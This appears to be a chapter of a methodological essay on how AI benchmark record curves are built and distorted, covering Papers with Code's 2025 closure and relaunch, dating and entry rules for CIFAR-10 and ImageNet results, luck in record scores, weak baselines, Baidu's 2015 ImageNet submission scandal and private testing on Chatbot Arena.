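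### The closure in 2025

According to Coursera, Meta shut down Papers with Code on 24 July 2025, apparently without telling its users. In *Paper With Code Redirects to GitHub*, a post on a forum for computer scientists, cqsyf reported that people noticed on 26 July that the site's address led to the project's GitHub page. The leaderboards and search function were gone, and there was no official notice. In *Missing dataset after PapersWithCode migration*, Arnaud wrote that he could no longer find datasets he had uploaded to the site and that he had received no notice.

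The closest thing to an inside account is a 2026 Hacker News comment by a user named jeffreysmith, who wrote that he had handled Facebook's purchase of Papers with Code and managed its team afterwards. He thought the company had abandoned the original mission and let the resource "rot". This suggests that the site had been declining for some time before it closed, but he did not explain why Meta shut it down when it did.

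Accounts differ on where the old address redirects. Codesota's *Papers with Code* (2026) says it leads to Trending Papers, a page run by Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Codesota offers a competing tracker and so has an interest in how people remember the closure, but commenters on Hacker News found the same redirect. The address most likely pointed to GitHub at first and to Hugging Face later.

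Coursera reports only a partnership between Hugging Face and Meta to replace Papers with Code, though the redirect led some people to think Hugging Face had bought the site. Julien Chaumond, Hugging Face's chief technology officer, announced the partnership the day after the closure. Trending Papers was a partial replacement at best, because it helps people find popular new papers but does not restore the old leaderboards.

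### What survives

The Papers with Code leaderboard data survives, so Codesota's statement that "the leaderboards are gone" is true only of the website. Papers with Code used to publish its whole database for download, and volunteers saved copies of the files from the end of July 2025. The paperswithcode Archive on Hugging Face, whose members are Christopher Akiki and Niels Rogge, has five parts.

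| Part of the archive | Rows |
|---|---|
| Papers with abstracts | 576,000 |
| Links between papers and code | 300,000 |
| Datasets | 15,000 |
| Methods | 8,730 |
| Evaluation tables | 2,250 |

The evaluation tables contain the benchmark results. The figure of 2,250 counts top-level entries, and in the *sota-extractor* format each of these is a task, such as image classification. A task can contain many datasets, each with its own leaderboard, so the number of leaderboards is probably much larger.

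The file *links between paper and code* also records whether a piece of code is official and whether the paper mentions it. This could help someone rerun an old method, but it is not evidence that the leaderboard score is correct. That score came from the paper or from whoever entered it.

### The relaunch

In mid-May 2026, Rogge, who works on Hugging Face's open-source team, launched a new Papers with Code at a slightly different address, paperswithcode.co. A week later, in *Relaunching PapersWithCode with new features* (2026), he reported that the site had about 3,000 results. He was adding more gradually, starting with the models in Transformers, Hugging Face's software library. Users can also submit a paper, and AI then fills in details such as its task, code and results.

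Rogge, posting as nielz_r (2026), described the checking in June in *Reviving Papers with Code*, the same Hacker News discussion in which the former manager posted. AI agents read the papers and generate the leaderboards, and Rogge verifies the results himself "for now". As in Benenson's arrangement, one person checks what others bring in, but agents can bring in results much faster than volunteers. Rogge gives no error rate in either of his two posts, for the agents alone or after his corrections.

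It is not entirely clear who owns the new site. Rogge first wrote that he had launched it himself. By August, he wrote on Hugging Face's blog that "we started a revival" (Rogge, 2026, *How Hugging Face Inference Endpoints, Jobs, and Buckets Power Search*). The site's database backups are in his personal account (nielsr, *paperswithcode-backups*). The site is probably best regarded as a Hugging Face project that depends heavily on one employee, just as Lim's and Benenson's trackers each depended on one person. That dependence is a risk for anyone who relies on the site.

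The new site has grown quickly, to more than 110,000 papers by August, according to a Korean summary of Rogge's post, PyTorchKR's *Hugging Face가 Papers with Code 논문 11만 편의 하이브리드 검색을 만든 방법* (2026). The archive has about five times as many. But a paper in the new site's search index does not necessarily have its results on a leaderboard. As of June, Rogge had extracted results only from prominent papers he already knew to be state of the art, and his examples were all recent systems. The archive and the older trackers are still better sources for results from before 2012, and Lim's blog has CIFAR-10 results for 2010 that the EFF notebook lacks.

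## From a table of results to a curve: dates, entry rules and missing results

The CIFAR-10 table that Eckersley and Nasser compiled for EFF gives a very short curve. The best accuracy is 80.0% in July 2011, 88.79% in June 2012 and 90.5% in December 2012. The table has no earlier records, so we can't tell whether the gain of nearly nine points in the first year was a jump or the usual pace.

Adding a single result removes the jump. Krizhevsky (2010), in *Convolutional Deep Belief Networks on CIFAR-10*, mentions a neural network that had reached 71.0% by the middle of 2010. With it included, the record rose by nine points in the year before July 2011 and by nearly nine in the year after. Adding the other results from 2010 and 2011 brings the jump back. Anyone drawing the curve has to decide how to date each result, which results to include and how to treat missing results, and each of these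 decisions changes the curve's shape on CIFAR-10.

### Which date counts

Most results become public more than once. Cireşan and colleagues released their 88.79% result on CIFAR-10 as a preprint in February 2012 and presented it at a conference in June. Eckersley and Nasser use the June date. The four-month difference matters because the early history of CIFAR-10 covers only about three years, though it would hardly matter on a curve that runs for decades.

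Dating results by conference can also hide a record. In January 2011, Cireşan and colleagues issued a technical report on a network with an accuracy of 80.49%, the best result until then. They presented the same result at a conference in mid-July, in *Flexible, High Performance Convolutional Neural Networks for Image Classification* (Ciresan et al., 2011). About two weeks earlier, another group had presented a system with 81.5% accuracy at a different conference. The network held the record for about five months by release date, but a state-of-the-art curve based on conference dates would leave it out.

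Release dates better show what people could do at a given time, but the first version of a paper may not contain the result. The June preprint of *Practical Bayesian Optimization of Machine Learning Algorithms* (Snoek, Larochelle and Adams, 2012) reports an accuracy of 85.02%. The 90.5% in EFF's table comes from a later version, so dating it by the June preprint would place it too early.

The AlexNet paper, *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, has a similar problem. The abstract on the conference's web listing gives a top-5 error of 18.9% on the 2010 test set, while the abstract in the paper gives 17.0%. The listing probably kept the text of an earlier draft. A volunteer who copied the number from the listing would make the result look almost two points worse.

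Placeholder dates can be wrong by many months. Eckersley and Nasser date the 79.6% result to 1 July 2011, but it goes back to a workshop in December 2010, and Cireşan and colleagues cite it as the previous best in their January report. Eckersley and Nasser also date the 80.0% result to 1 July 2011, so the 79.6% result never appears in the running best.

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* has a more cautious rule. If the researchers know only that some progress happened between 2010 and 2015, they report it in 2015. Likewise, they record a value somewhere between 10 and 12 as 10. The curve then shows the best result they are confident of at each date, which may be lower than the best that existed.

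This rule moves results with uncertain dates later, so the curve can lag behind the real history but should not run ahead of it. It can also create a false jump. Suppose a record rises by one point a year, from 50 in 2010 to 56 in 2016. The only result found in between is the 51 from 2011, and its date is known only to fall between 2010 and 2015. The rule puts it in 2015, so the curve rises by one point in five years and then by five points in the next year.

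### Results that first appeared as software

The CIFAR-10 results from Krizhevsky's *cuda-convnet*, a program for training neural networks on graphics cards, are the hardest to put a date on. He created the project on 29 June 2011, and its page lists four error rates.

| Error on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy | Training pictures | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26% | 74% | Unaltered | 80 seconds |
| 18% | 82% | Unaltered | 20 minutes |
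| 13% | 87% | With shifted and mirrored copies | 25 minutes |
| 11% | 89% | With shifted and mirrored copies | 75 minutes |

*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* repeats the last two figures and refers readers to the code for details. Eckersley and Nasser list only the 89% and give it the paper's date, December 2012. If the code page already had these results when the project began, a curve based on the paper would show the neural networks' gain almost a year and a half late.

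The page does not give a date for any of the four figures. The 11% error is probably not from 2011. The AlexNet paper attributes the improvement from 13% to 11% to a step that scales down a unit's output when other units at the same position are very active. According to the project's list of changes, Krizhevsky added such a layer on 13 March 2012.

Krizhevsky's 13% error is harder to date, because it could be from any time between June 2011 and December 2012. Under AI Impacts' rule it belongs in December 2012. Cireşan and colleagues had already reached 88.79% accuracy by then, so Krizhevsky's 87% would not be a record and would not appear on the curve. But if he posted it in the summer of 2011, it was the best result at the time by more than five percentage points.

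Citations can also give the wrong date. Snoek and colleagues used the network with 18% error and linked to its settings in the code release, but credited it to Krizhevsky's 2009 thesis. The network in that thesis reached only 65% accuracy, according to Krizhevsky. Anyone who followed the citation would date 82% accuracy at least two years too early, and the curve would then show no progress until 2012.

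### Which entries to allow

Adding shifted and mirrored copies of the training images makes a large difference. Cireşan and colleagues trained the same network with and without random shifts of up to 5%. The shifts cut its average error from 28.87% to 20.26%, and a larger network brought it down to 19.51%. Under a rule that forbids altered copies, their record accuracy of 80.49% falls to about 71%, no better than the neural network from the middle of 2010.

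There are reasonable arguments for both rules. The copies contain no pictures from outside the benchmark, and anyone can make them. But they rely on a person's knowledge that a cat is still a cat when it moves a little to the left, which a learning system might be expected to learn for itself.

Some records, including the 88.79%, come from an ensemble, a group of systems that combine their answers. Cireşan and colleagues write that combining several networks cuts the error rate by 30–40%. If that range holds for CIFAR-10, one of their networks alone would have had an error rate of about 16–19%, or an accuracy of 81–84%. The record at the end of 2011 was 82%, so most of the apparent jump to 88.79% may have come from combining several networks.

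The entry rules also need to cover extra training data. In August 2010 Krizhevsky reached 78.9% with a network that first learned from 1.6 million small pictures without using their labels. He notes that this collection includes 13.2% of the pictures in CIFAR-10. If the test set has its proportional share, the network had seen about 1,300 of the 10,000 test pictures before it was tested. It could not simply memorise the answers, because it did not see the labels for those pictures, but strict rules would still exclude this result.

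Even networks that use only the benchmark's own training set can differ in how much of it they train on. Researchers usually hold back part of the set to choose a network's settings, and some then add that part for a final round of training. *Hyperband* (2016), another paper on automatic tuning, explains that its CIFAR-10 results looked worse than earlier ones partly because the earlier networks had trained on 25% more pictures in this way. Adding the held-back pictures and training for longer gave an error of 17.0%.

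A table may also include human results. Benenson's *Classification datasets results* lists a person's 2011 accuracy on CIFAR-10 as 94%, higher than that of almost all the systems on the list. The source is an unpublished piece called "Lessons learned from manually classifying CIFAR-10". A script that computed the running best from this list would find no further records until 2015 and would miss the rise of neural networks completely. Eckersley and Nasser left the human result out.

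Removing an entry can make the next one look like a larger improvement. Eckersley and Nasser's ImageNet table lists errors of 7.4% in August 2014, the withdrawn 4.58% in April 2015 and 3.57% in December. Excluding the withdrawn result increases the December improvement from about one percentage point to almost four. A curve of real progress should exclude it, though researchers in the summer of 2015 may well have believed that someone had already reached 4.58%.

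### CIFAR-10 with the missing results restored

The table below gives the running best under two rules, using the earliest known date for each result. The open rule allows any program. The strict rule allows only single systems that trained on the benchmark's own unaltered pictures. The table excludes the undated 87% and 89% results from the code page.

| Date | Running best, open rule | Running best, strict rule |
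|---|---|---|
| June 2010 | 74.5% | 74.5% |
| August 2010 | 78.9% | 74.5% |
| December 2010 | 79.6% | 79.6% |
| January 2011 | 80.49% | 79.6% |
| June 2011 | 80.49% | 80.0% |
| July 2011 | 81.5% | 81.5% |
| December 2011 | 82.0% | 82.0% |
| February 2012 | 88.79% | 82.0% |
| June 2012 | 88.79% | 85.02% |
| December 2012 | 90.5% | 85.02% |

The open curve contains a clear jump. The record rose by 3.1 points in the sixteen months from August 2010 to December 2011, then by 6.8 points in the next two months. Most of the progress before July 2011 had already happened by August 2010, so the steady nine points a year that came from adding only the 71.0% was misleading. Progress was also fast before August 2010, since the record had been only 65% in 2009.

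The strict curve has no comparable jump in 2012. It rose by 2.4 points in the year to December 2011 and by another 3.0 in the following six months, so progress sped up somewhat. Even this speedup is uncertain, because *Hyperband* reports a failed attempt to reproduce the 85.02% result, even though Snoek and colleagues had supplied the settings. Dropping that result hardly changes the curve, since the next candidate is a network from July 2012 with 84.4%, apparently also trained on unaltered pictures.

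The open rule seems right for measuring what anyone could achieve, since a user who needs to sort photographs doesn't care whether one network or eight did the sorting. The strict rule better shows whether the networks themselves had improved. Part of the jump in the open curve came from combining networks and altering pictures, which researchers had done for years on other benchmarks, so the jump only partly supports the claim that neural networks arrived suddenly.

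The undated results from *cuda-convnet* could still change the open curve. If Krizhevsky posted the 87% in the summer of 2011, the jump happened then and was about 5.5 points, and the 88.79% of February 2012 was an ordinary improvement of 1.8 points. The curve would still have a jump, but it would come half a year earlier and from a different group. It would also no longer depend on an ensemble, because Krizhevsky's figures are for single networks.

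In February 2012, Cireşan and colleagues still gave 81.5% as the best earlier result by others. This is weak evidence that the 87% result was not yet public, because they may not have checked a web page for code, or may not have counted a result without a paper.

### What happens in the gaps

A running best stays at the last record until a new result beats it. Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022) filled in a value for each day this way when they compared curves from Papers with Code in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*. The alternative is to draw a straight line from one record to the next.

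Both methods give the wrong record for the end of 2011 on EFF's CIFAR-10 table. Carrying the 80.0% forward gives a value two points too low. Drawing a straight line to the June 2012 result gives about 84.6%, which no published paper had reached by then. Carrying forward is safer because every value on the curve is a result that somebody reported, but each missing record makes a flat stretch longer and the next step taller.

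Take a benchmark whose record rises by one point every four months, and a tracker that has a one-in-three chance of including each record, independently of the others. The probability that two neighbouring records in the tracker are k points apart is

P(k) = (1/3) × (2/3)^(k−1).

The average distance is three points, but about one in eight is six points or more, since (2/3)^5 is about 0.13. A six-point distance appears on the curve as two years without progress followed by a sudden jump, even though the real progress happened at a constant rate.

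The steps are more likely to mislead someone looking at the chart than to distort a careful calculation. If the dates are correct, the remaining records still lie on the same straight line. When AI Impacts measures a jump in years of progress, it subtracts the years that passed, so a leap of six points after two flat years counts as on trend. Wrong dates and uneven gaps are a more serious problem. A tracker that includes famous results but omits the small records just before them will make the famous results look further ahead than they were.

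Sparse data can also hide a jump. EFF's table spreads the rise from 80.0% to 88.79% over almost a year, but in the fuller series, 6.8 of those 8.8 percentage points came within two months.

### How much the trackers leave out

The chance of one in three is close to the best available estimate for Papers with Code, which comes from Ott and colleagues. They picked ten language datasets and ten vision datasets at random and used Google Scholar to find 7,595 papers that had introduced or cited them. They then read a random sample of 365 of the citing papers and found that 14, or 3.84%, had set a record.

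If the same share holds for all 7,595 papers, about 291 of them set records. Papers with Code had records from 95, or 32.6%. Ott and colleagues considered this sufficient for studying thousands of benchmarks together, but it gives much less assurance about the exact shape of a single curve.

The estimate is rough. They chose the sample size to give a 5% margin of error, but the share they were measuring turned out to be below 5%. With only 14 papers, chance alone leaves a range of roughly 20% to 55% for the coverage. They also decided whether a result had been a record by comparing it with Papers with Code, which lacks many of the records. Some of the 14 may therefore have beaten the results on the site without setting a record, in which case the true coverage is higher than a third.

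The coverage could also be lower, because the paper is ambiguous. At one point, Ott and colleagues describe checking for records that Papers with Code did not already contain. If all 14 were missing from the site, the 291 would be in addition to the 95, and the coverage would be only about a quarter.

Coverage is probably worse for the years before 2012. In the data that Ott and colleagues used, the number of benchmarks only starts to rise in 2013. They also cite an earlier analysis which found that Papers with Code is biased towards recent work and that most of the papers it omits have few citations. A paper with few citations still belongs on the curve if it improved the record, even by half a point.

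Many benchmarks have too few results to judge whether progress was gradual. Ott and colleagues counted 3,765 benchmarks with at least one result, but only 1,935 of them (51%) had results from three or more different times. Comparing one pace with another requires at least three points, because two give only a single slope. The number of usable curves is lower still, because a result from a third date may not have set a record.

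AI Impacts does not test a point for a jump if fewer than two points come before it, or if the researchers expect that earlier data are missing. Under these rules, the 88.79% result would not qualify using EFF's table, because the only two earlier results there have the same date. When AI Impacts collected data itself, it searched hardest in the period just before an apparent jump, because a missing record there would distort the result most.

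AI Impacts also drew a conclusion from incomplete data for the *Great Eastern*, a nineteenth-century steamship. It had no full series for the world's largest ship, but it had one for the Royal Navy, and it knew that a recent navy ship had been the largest in the world. The world record can never be below the navy's, so the world record could not have been rising faster than the navy's in the years leading up to that ship. The *Great Eastern* was far ahead even of the navy's trend, so it must have been a jump.

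The same reasoning works for CIFAR-10. If 82% was the best result anywhere at the end of 2011, any record still missing from 2010 or 2011 would raise the earlier part of the curve and make the climb to 82% less steep, so the jump in February 2012 would stand out even more. The argument fails only if someone had already beaten 82% by then, as Krizhevsky may have with his 87%. A copy of the *cuda-convnet* page saved in 2011 could show whether he had.

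## Selective reporting and lucky scores

In 2012 Cireşan and colleagues set an MNIST record with a system that got 23 of the 10,000 test digits wrong. A year later another group got 21 wrong, and this 0.21% error rate is the new record in Eckersley and Nasser's data. A difference of two digits is far too small to show that the second system was better. Every test score includes some luck, and a curve of record scores is built from the luckiest ones. Researchers also choose which results to publish and which older systems to compare them with. Some of these choices smooth the curve, and others add jumps that never happened.

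### How many records luck can set

Suppose a system has a true error rate p, the rate it would have on an unlimited supply of similar digits. On a test set of n digits, its score will typically differ from p by about one standard error:

√(p(1−p)/n).

For an error rate of p = 0.23% and n = 10,000 test images, the standard error is about 0.048 percentage points, or roughly five misclassified digits. A gap of two digits is well within one standard error.

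Now suppose that 50 groups enter one after another and that all 50 systems are equally good. The first sets a record automatically. The second has a one-in-two chance of beating the first, the third has a one-in-three chance of being the best of three, and so on. Ignoring ties, the expected number of records is

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/50 ≈ 4.5.

This sum is called the fiftieth harmonic number. The curve would show three or four improvements although nobody had made any progress.

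The false improvements can also be large. At a true error rate of 0.40%, each system gets about 40 digits wrong, with a standard error of 6.3. The best of 50 independent scores tends to be about 2.25 standard errors better than average, which is about 26 wrong digits, or 0.26%. Most of this gain comes from the first ten entrants, which account for 2.9 of the expected records and bring the best score down to about 0.30%. The next forty add only 1.6 expected records and remove four or five more errors. Luck therefore tends to produce a curve that falls quickly and then levels off, which is easy to mistake for gradual progress with diminishing returns.

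In reality the systems' mistakes aren't independent, because all the systems are scored on the same test set. Some MNIST digits are so badly written that nearly every system gets them wrong. If the test set contains many of these, all the scores get worse together and the gaps between them stay the same. If 30 of each system's 40 errors are on such digits and only the other 10 vary from system to system, the typical spread is √10, or about 3.2 digits, and the best of 50 systems would have an error of about 0.33% instead of 0.26%. Luck would still produce nearly as many records, apart from ties, but they would be smaller.

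Even if the two systems failed on mostly the same digits, the 2013 record wouldn't be convincing. If they shared 21 errors, the comparison would depend on the two digits that only the earlier system missed, and with two equally good systems, both digits would favor the newer one a quarter of the time. A network's score also varies slightly between training runs because each starts from random weights. One of the few MNIST results that Eckersley and Nasser list with a margin of error is 0.35% ± 0.03%, a margin of three digits either way.

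Luck cannot explain the jumps at the centre of the dispute over neural networks. On CIFAR-10, the standard error at 82% accuracy is about 0.4 percentage points, so the rise from there to 88.79% in February 2012 was nearly 18 standard errors. AlexNet's ten-point lead in the 2012 ImageNet contest was about 70 standard errors, because the test set had 100,000 pictures and the standard error was therefore smaller. But the CIFAR-10 records of 2011 were only one to three standard errors apart. If luck raised some of those scores, the real trend before 2012 was flatter and the jump was slightly larger than it looks.

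MNIST is harder to judge. The step from 0.40% in 2003 to 0.39% in 2006 was a difference of one test image, which is not meaningful. Luck alone probably didn't produce the 0.23% error, since only four of the 22 results that Eckersley and Nasser list up to mid-2012 have an error of 0.40% or less, far fewer than 50 equally good entrants. None of the 25 results they list from after the 0.21% record beats it, and the network with their best CIFAR-10 score got only 0.32% on MNIST. We would expect this if the record was partly lucky, though many researchers may have stopped trying to beat it by then.

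### Stopping once the record falls

After AlexNet, the ImageNet record improved fairly smoothly for years, although a few ideas produced most of the gains. Ryan Greenblatt, in *Researcher incentives cause smoother progress on benchmarks*, lists about ten, including more computing power. He suggests that the curve is smooth partly because researchers who want a record tune a new system until it passes the old one and then stop. A powerful idea may therefore first appear as a small improvement, with the rest of its benefit appearing in later papers.

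Greenblatt's example is batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network during training to keep them in a steady range. He writes that removing it from later networks would greatly harm their performance, even after retuning. But *Batch Normalization* (2015), which introduced the technique, reduced the record top-5 error only from 4.94% to 4.82%. The difference is 120 pictures out of 100,000, which is less than two standard errors.

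The technique was certainly a larger advance than this suggests. With batch normalisation and some adjusted settings, a network matched the original network's accuracy after 2.1 million training steps instead of 31 million. With a higher learning rate, which makes larger adjustments at each step, accuracy rose from 72.2% to 74.8%.

The dates fit Greenblatt's explanation less well. The 4.94% result came from *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015), which appeared in the same month as the batch normalisation paper. In January the record had been 5.98%, from Baidu's *Deep Image* (2015). The batch normalisation paper's comparison table includes the 5.98% and the 2014 contest winner's 6.67%, but the paper mentions 4.94% only in the text. Its authors probably did most of the work before they knew of that result, although they may have tuned their final combination of six networks to beat it.

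If *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* had come out a month later, batch normalisation would have cut the record by about a fifth, from 5.98% to 4.82%. The step from 4.94% to 4.82% looks small largely because two groups made big improvements at the same time. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* reported the 4.94%, beating the 5.98% record by a full percentage point. The same group's entry in the 2014 contest had an error of 8.06%.

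Greenblatt accepts that researchers may beat a record by a lot when doing so is easy, and gives residual networks, which reached 3.57% error in December 2015, as a likely example. This makes his argument hard to test, because it fits both small and large steps. He calls the argument "likely" but says he wrote it quickly.

One reply to his post offers another explanation. It points out that accuracy on ImageNet was already above 90%, where even a major advance can add only a few points, and that some of the remaining errors are mistakes in the labels. Another commenter thinks benchmarks quickly stop being useful measures, so ImageNet tracked the general progress of neural networks for only a few years. On that view, smooth progress on ImageNet after those years is little evidence about the field.

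Greenblatt concludes that smooth benchmark curves are weak evidence that AI will progress smoothly in future, when much more money may be involved and researchers may have different incentives. One commenter agrees that the incentive adds points to the curve but doesn't think it prevents jumps. Another sees little difference in the incentives, since many people will probably be working hard for tiny improvements just before human-level AI too. This commenter thinks smoothness depends on whether the technology is mature. Early aeroplanes improved in leaps, while airliners now improve modestly from year to year. A further reply is that researchers may not find the best ideas in a sensible order, so a simple, powerful one could still turn up late.

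If the incentive works as Greenblatt describes, it smooths curves, so progress before 2012 may have been more abrupt than the records suggest. It didn't hide the CIFAR-10 jump of February 2012. It probably affected early benchmarks less, because researchers can only stop at a record they know about, and Lim's public list of CIFAR-10 results did not appear until 2011.

### Weak comparison methods

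Authors choose which older system to compare against and often run it themselves, but they have less reason to tune it carefully than their own system. This can make an ordinary result look like a large advance.

The best-known evidence comes from information retrieval, where systems rank documents by how well they match a query. Researchers have long tested these systems on document collections from TREC, a yearly contest. They score the rankings by average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high when the relevant documents are near the top.

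Armstrong, Moffat and colleagues (2009), in *Improvements that don't add up*, collected results from two major conferences between 1998 and 2008. A shorter paper, *Relative Significance is Insufficient*, by Armstrong, Zobel and colleagues, gives the details. Many of the 108 papers with usable scores claimed significant improvements, but scores on the standard search task showed no upward trend over the decade, and only three papers beat the best automatic entry from the original contests. On one collection, the free search program Terrier beat all but four of the results published since its release in 2005. Scores on one web search task did continue to improve.

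Each paper may well be honest about its own experiment. A researcher adds a new idea to a mediocre system and reports an improvement. The next researcher starts from another mediocre system and does the same, and nobody checks whether the ideas still help when combined. Lin (2018) contrasts this with language processing research, where authors usually copy the previous paper's results table and add a row for their system. Lin thinks reviewers there would be unlikely to accept the "cherry-picked points of comparison" common in retrieval.

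Kharazmi, Scholer and colleagues (2016) argue in *Examining Additivity and Weak Baselines* that readers have taken the retrieval finding too far. The original charts compare systems given only short queries with records set by systems that usually had longer descriptions of what the user wanted. When Kharazmi and colleagues compared short-query results with short-query records, some published systems beat the record on every collection they replotted, and on two collections most did. The field had made some progress, although researchers did habitually compare their systems with weak ones. Kharazmi and colleagues also added newer techniques to 71 contest entries and found that a technique's gain over a weak system poorly predicted its gain over a strong one. Some techniques made strong systems worse.

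A running best is fairly safe from this problem because it uses actual scores rather than claimed gains. On most of these collections, it would have been nearly flat. Adding up the improvements that papers claim would wrongly suggest a decade of steady progress. The original contest records may have been a little lucky, as Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge, since the best entry in a large pool usually is. But later researchers had years to study the collections, which should have given them an advantage.

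In *Critically Examining the "Neural Hype"* (2019), Yang, Lu and colleagues asked whether neural networks had changed this. They found 109 papers from 2005 onwards that reported scores on one TREC collection, 18 of which used neural methods.

| | Average precision |
|---|---|
| Middle entry in the 2004 contest, short queries | 0.258 |
| Best entry in the 2004 contest | 0.333 |
| Best later result, from 2009 | 0.369 |
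| Best neural result by early 2019 | 0.328 |

A third of the papers used a baseline that scored below the median contest entry, including eight of the 18 neural papers. Yang and colleagues added five neural systems to a well-tuned older one, and only one produced a statistically significant gain, from 0.303 to 0.315 in one version of the test. They had little training data and used one software package's versions of the networks, so other neural systems might have done better. They mention a new system with a reported score of 0.538 on a different measure, compared with 0.472 for their own best system. Still, anyone who had judged by the claimed improvements would have dated the success of neural networks in this field several years too early.

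Weak comparison methods can also distort the running best. *On the Difficulty of Evaluating Baselines* (Rendle, Zhang and Koren, 2019) examines programs that predict how users will rate films. The benchmark, MovieLens 10M, contains ten million ratings and scores programs by their typical prediction error, so lower is better. Between 2013 and 2017, the best error among newly proposed methods fell from 0.7815 to 0.7634, which appeared to be steady progress.

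Rendle and colleagues then reran older methods. One describes each user and each film by a list of numbers and predicts a rating from how well the two lists match. Other researchers had reported an error of 0.8197 for a version of this method. With a careful set-up, Rendle and colleagues got 0.7633, slightly better than every newer method. Adding ideas that had been known for about a decade lowered the error to 0.7485. If someone had tuned the older methods this well in 2013, the curve would have shown no progress over the next four years.

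Koren and Rendle had developed some of the older methods, so they knew how to get the best results from them and had an interest in the outcome. They also admit that better tuning might improve the newer methods. Their result is still a reason to be wary of smooth curves, because newer methods can set a series of records while catching up with what a neglected older method could already do.

The usual safeguards would not have caught this. Many of the papers reported statistically significant gains, but a significance test only measures how much scores vary within one set-up, so it can't show that the set-up was poor. Searching over a method's settings didn't solve the problem either. Rendle and colleagues suspect that people without experience of a method often search the wrong range or overlook important steps.

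A contest with a prize for the best score, however a team achieved it, did work. Netflix, then mainly a DVD rental company, offered a prize for better predictions of film ratings, and entrants kept retuning the same basic method. Its reported error on one of the contest's test sets fell from 0.9094 to 0.8985. Entrants considered a difference of 0.01 large, and better tuning alone reduced the error by about as much as a year of later progress in the contest.

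If the engineered methods were poorly tuned, the jump when neural networks arrived would look larger than it was. This is less of a concern for the ImageNet contest, where each team entered its own system and had a strong incentive to tune it well, than for tables in which the researchers who introduced a new network ran all the older methods themselves.

Outdated comparisons are a related problem. In *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?*, Aitken, Abdalla and colleagues (2023) read 100 papers from a 2022 conference on language processing and found 73 claims of a new best result. Some claims were for restricted settings, such as learning from only a few examples. The earlier best results dated from January 2020 on average for the ten papers with the largest gains, and from August 2020 for the ten with the smallest.

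This is the expected direction, but the evidence is thin. It rests on twenty papers and a difference of seven months, and two of the ten largest gains were over results from 2022. A comparison with an old result can also be fair. If nobody had improved on a result for three years, a large gain over it is a real jump. The comparison is misleading only if the paper left out better results from the years between.

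The smallest positive gain in the survey, averaged over each paper's tests, was 0.81%. If authors usually stopped as soon as they passed the record, as Greenblatt suggests, we would expect some gains much closer to zero, though reviewers may reject papers with tiny gains. One paper claimed a new best result in its abstract but scored 18.8% worse on average than the earlier best results, which is a reason to build curves from reported scores rather than from claims of a new record.

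### Unpublished attempts and the Baidu case

Researchers rarely publish failures. Leaving them out doesn't change the running best, but readers can't tell how many attempts were made, so they can't judge how lucky a record is. An error of 0.26% on MNIST is much more impressive from a single attempt than as the best of fifty.

ImageNet's organisers tried to limit this kind of luck. They kept the test labels secret and required researchers to submit their system's answers to a server, at most twice a week. In May 2015 ImageNet (2015) announced that one group had got around the limit by using several accounts. In a second notice in June, it identified the group as the Baidu team behind *Deep Image*. Between 28 November 2014 and 13 May 2015, the team had used at least 30 accounts to make at least 200 submissions, including more than 40 in five days in March.

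The organisers said the extra submissions gave the team two advantages. It could submit many slightly different versions and report the luckiest, and it could use the test results to decide what to work on next. The first advantage was probably small. If 200 equally good versions made independent errors, the best would beat the average by about 0.18 percentage points. Versions of one system share most of their errors, so the real gain would be lower. The official limit already allowed about 47 submissions over the same period, with an expected gain of up to 0.15 points, so the extra submissions added very little to the gain from luck.

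The second advantage could be much larger because it accumulates. Keeping only the changes that help on the test pictures gradually fits a system to those pictures. The team's reported error fell from 5.98% in January to 4.58% in the spring, far more than luck could explain, but there is no way to tell how much of that improvement would have carried over to new pictures.

The organisers told the team that its results were not directly comparable with others and asked it not to submit anything for twelve months. The team apologised for what it called a mistake and withdrew the paper in July. Baidu dismissed the team's lead scientist, as Stephen Chen reported in the *South China Morning Post*.

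Eckersley and Nasser date the 4.58% result to 10 April 2015, but *Deep Image* has no version from that day. The result more likely comes from the 11 May version, since the organisers noticed the irregularities three days later. Eckersley and Nasser's table also lacks the three records just before this result.

| Date | Top-5 error | In EFF's table? |
|---|---|---|
| August 2014 | 6.67% | No (7.4% instead) |
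| January 2015 | 5.98% (Baidu) | No |
| February 2015 | 4.94% | No |
| February 2015 | 4.82% | No |
| May 2015 | 4.58% (Baidu, withdrawn) | Yes, as April |
| December 2015 | 3.57% | Yes |

With these results restored, removing the withdrawn one increases the December improvement from 1.0 to only 1.25 percentage points, not to almost four. The 5.98% result is also doubtful, because the excessive submissions began before January. Without it, the record would have fallen by 1.7 points in one step in February. A false record usually also creates its own jump when it appears.

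CIFAR-10 and MNIST had no such protection because their test labels are public, so researchers can test as many versions as they like without anyone counting the attempts. An essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems mentions more than 15,000 papers with CIFAR-10 results, each probably based on many more tests. Tuning on the test set is a greater worry than luck. If each of the 15,000 papers had reported one system, and all were equally good, luck would have set only about ten records, since the harmonic number grows very slowly.

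The damage seems to have been limited. According to the essay, popular systems rank in largely the same order on CIFAR-10 as on ImageNet, and in the same order on a deliberately different dataset of ImageNet's size. Their scores, however, differ between datasets. So the order of the records on an early curve is probably more reliable than the size of the steps between them. Tests on newly collected pictures can help check those sizes.

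### Private tests and chosen benchmarks

Companies now have much more at stake in leaderboard rankings. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare answers from two anonymous AI models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings, much as chess organisations do with game results. Singh and colleagues found that the site let a few companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions shortly before it released its Llama 4 models in 2025, and Google tested ten between January and March.

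To measure the effect, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points. If that is the usual 95% margin, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high by luck. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

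Their paper also simulates the practice but gives inconsistent summaries of the result, a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. Both figures include real differences between versions, and choosing a better version is a legitimate improvement if the company then releases it, which the site did not guarantee. Many of the paper's authors work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, but the experiment with identical copies is still convincing. Private selection makes a curve jump because a company can release its luckiest score all at once. It also makes it harder for companies that get only one attempt to overtake the leader.

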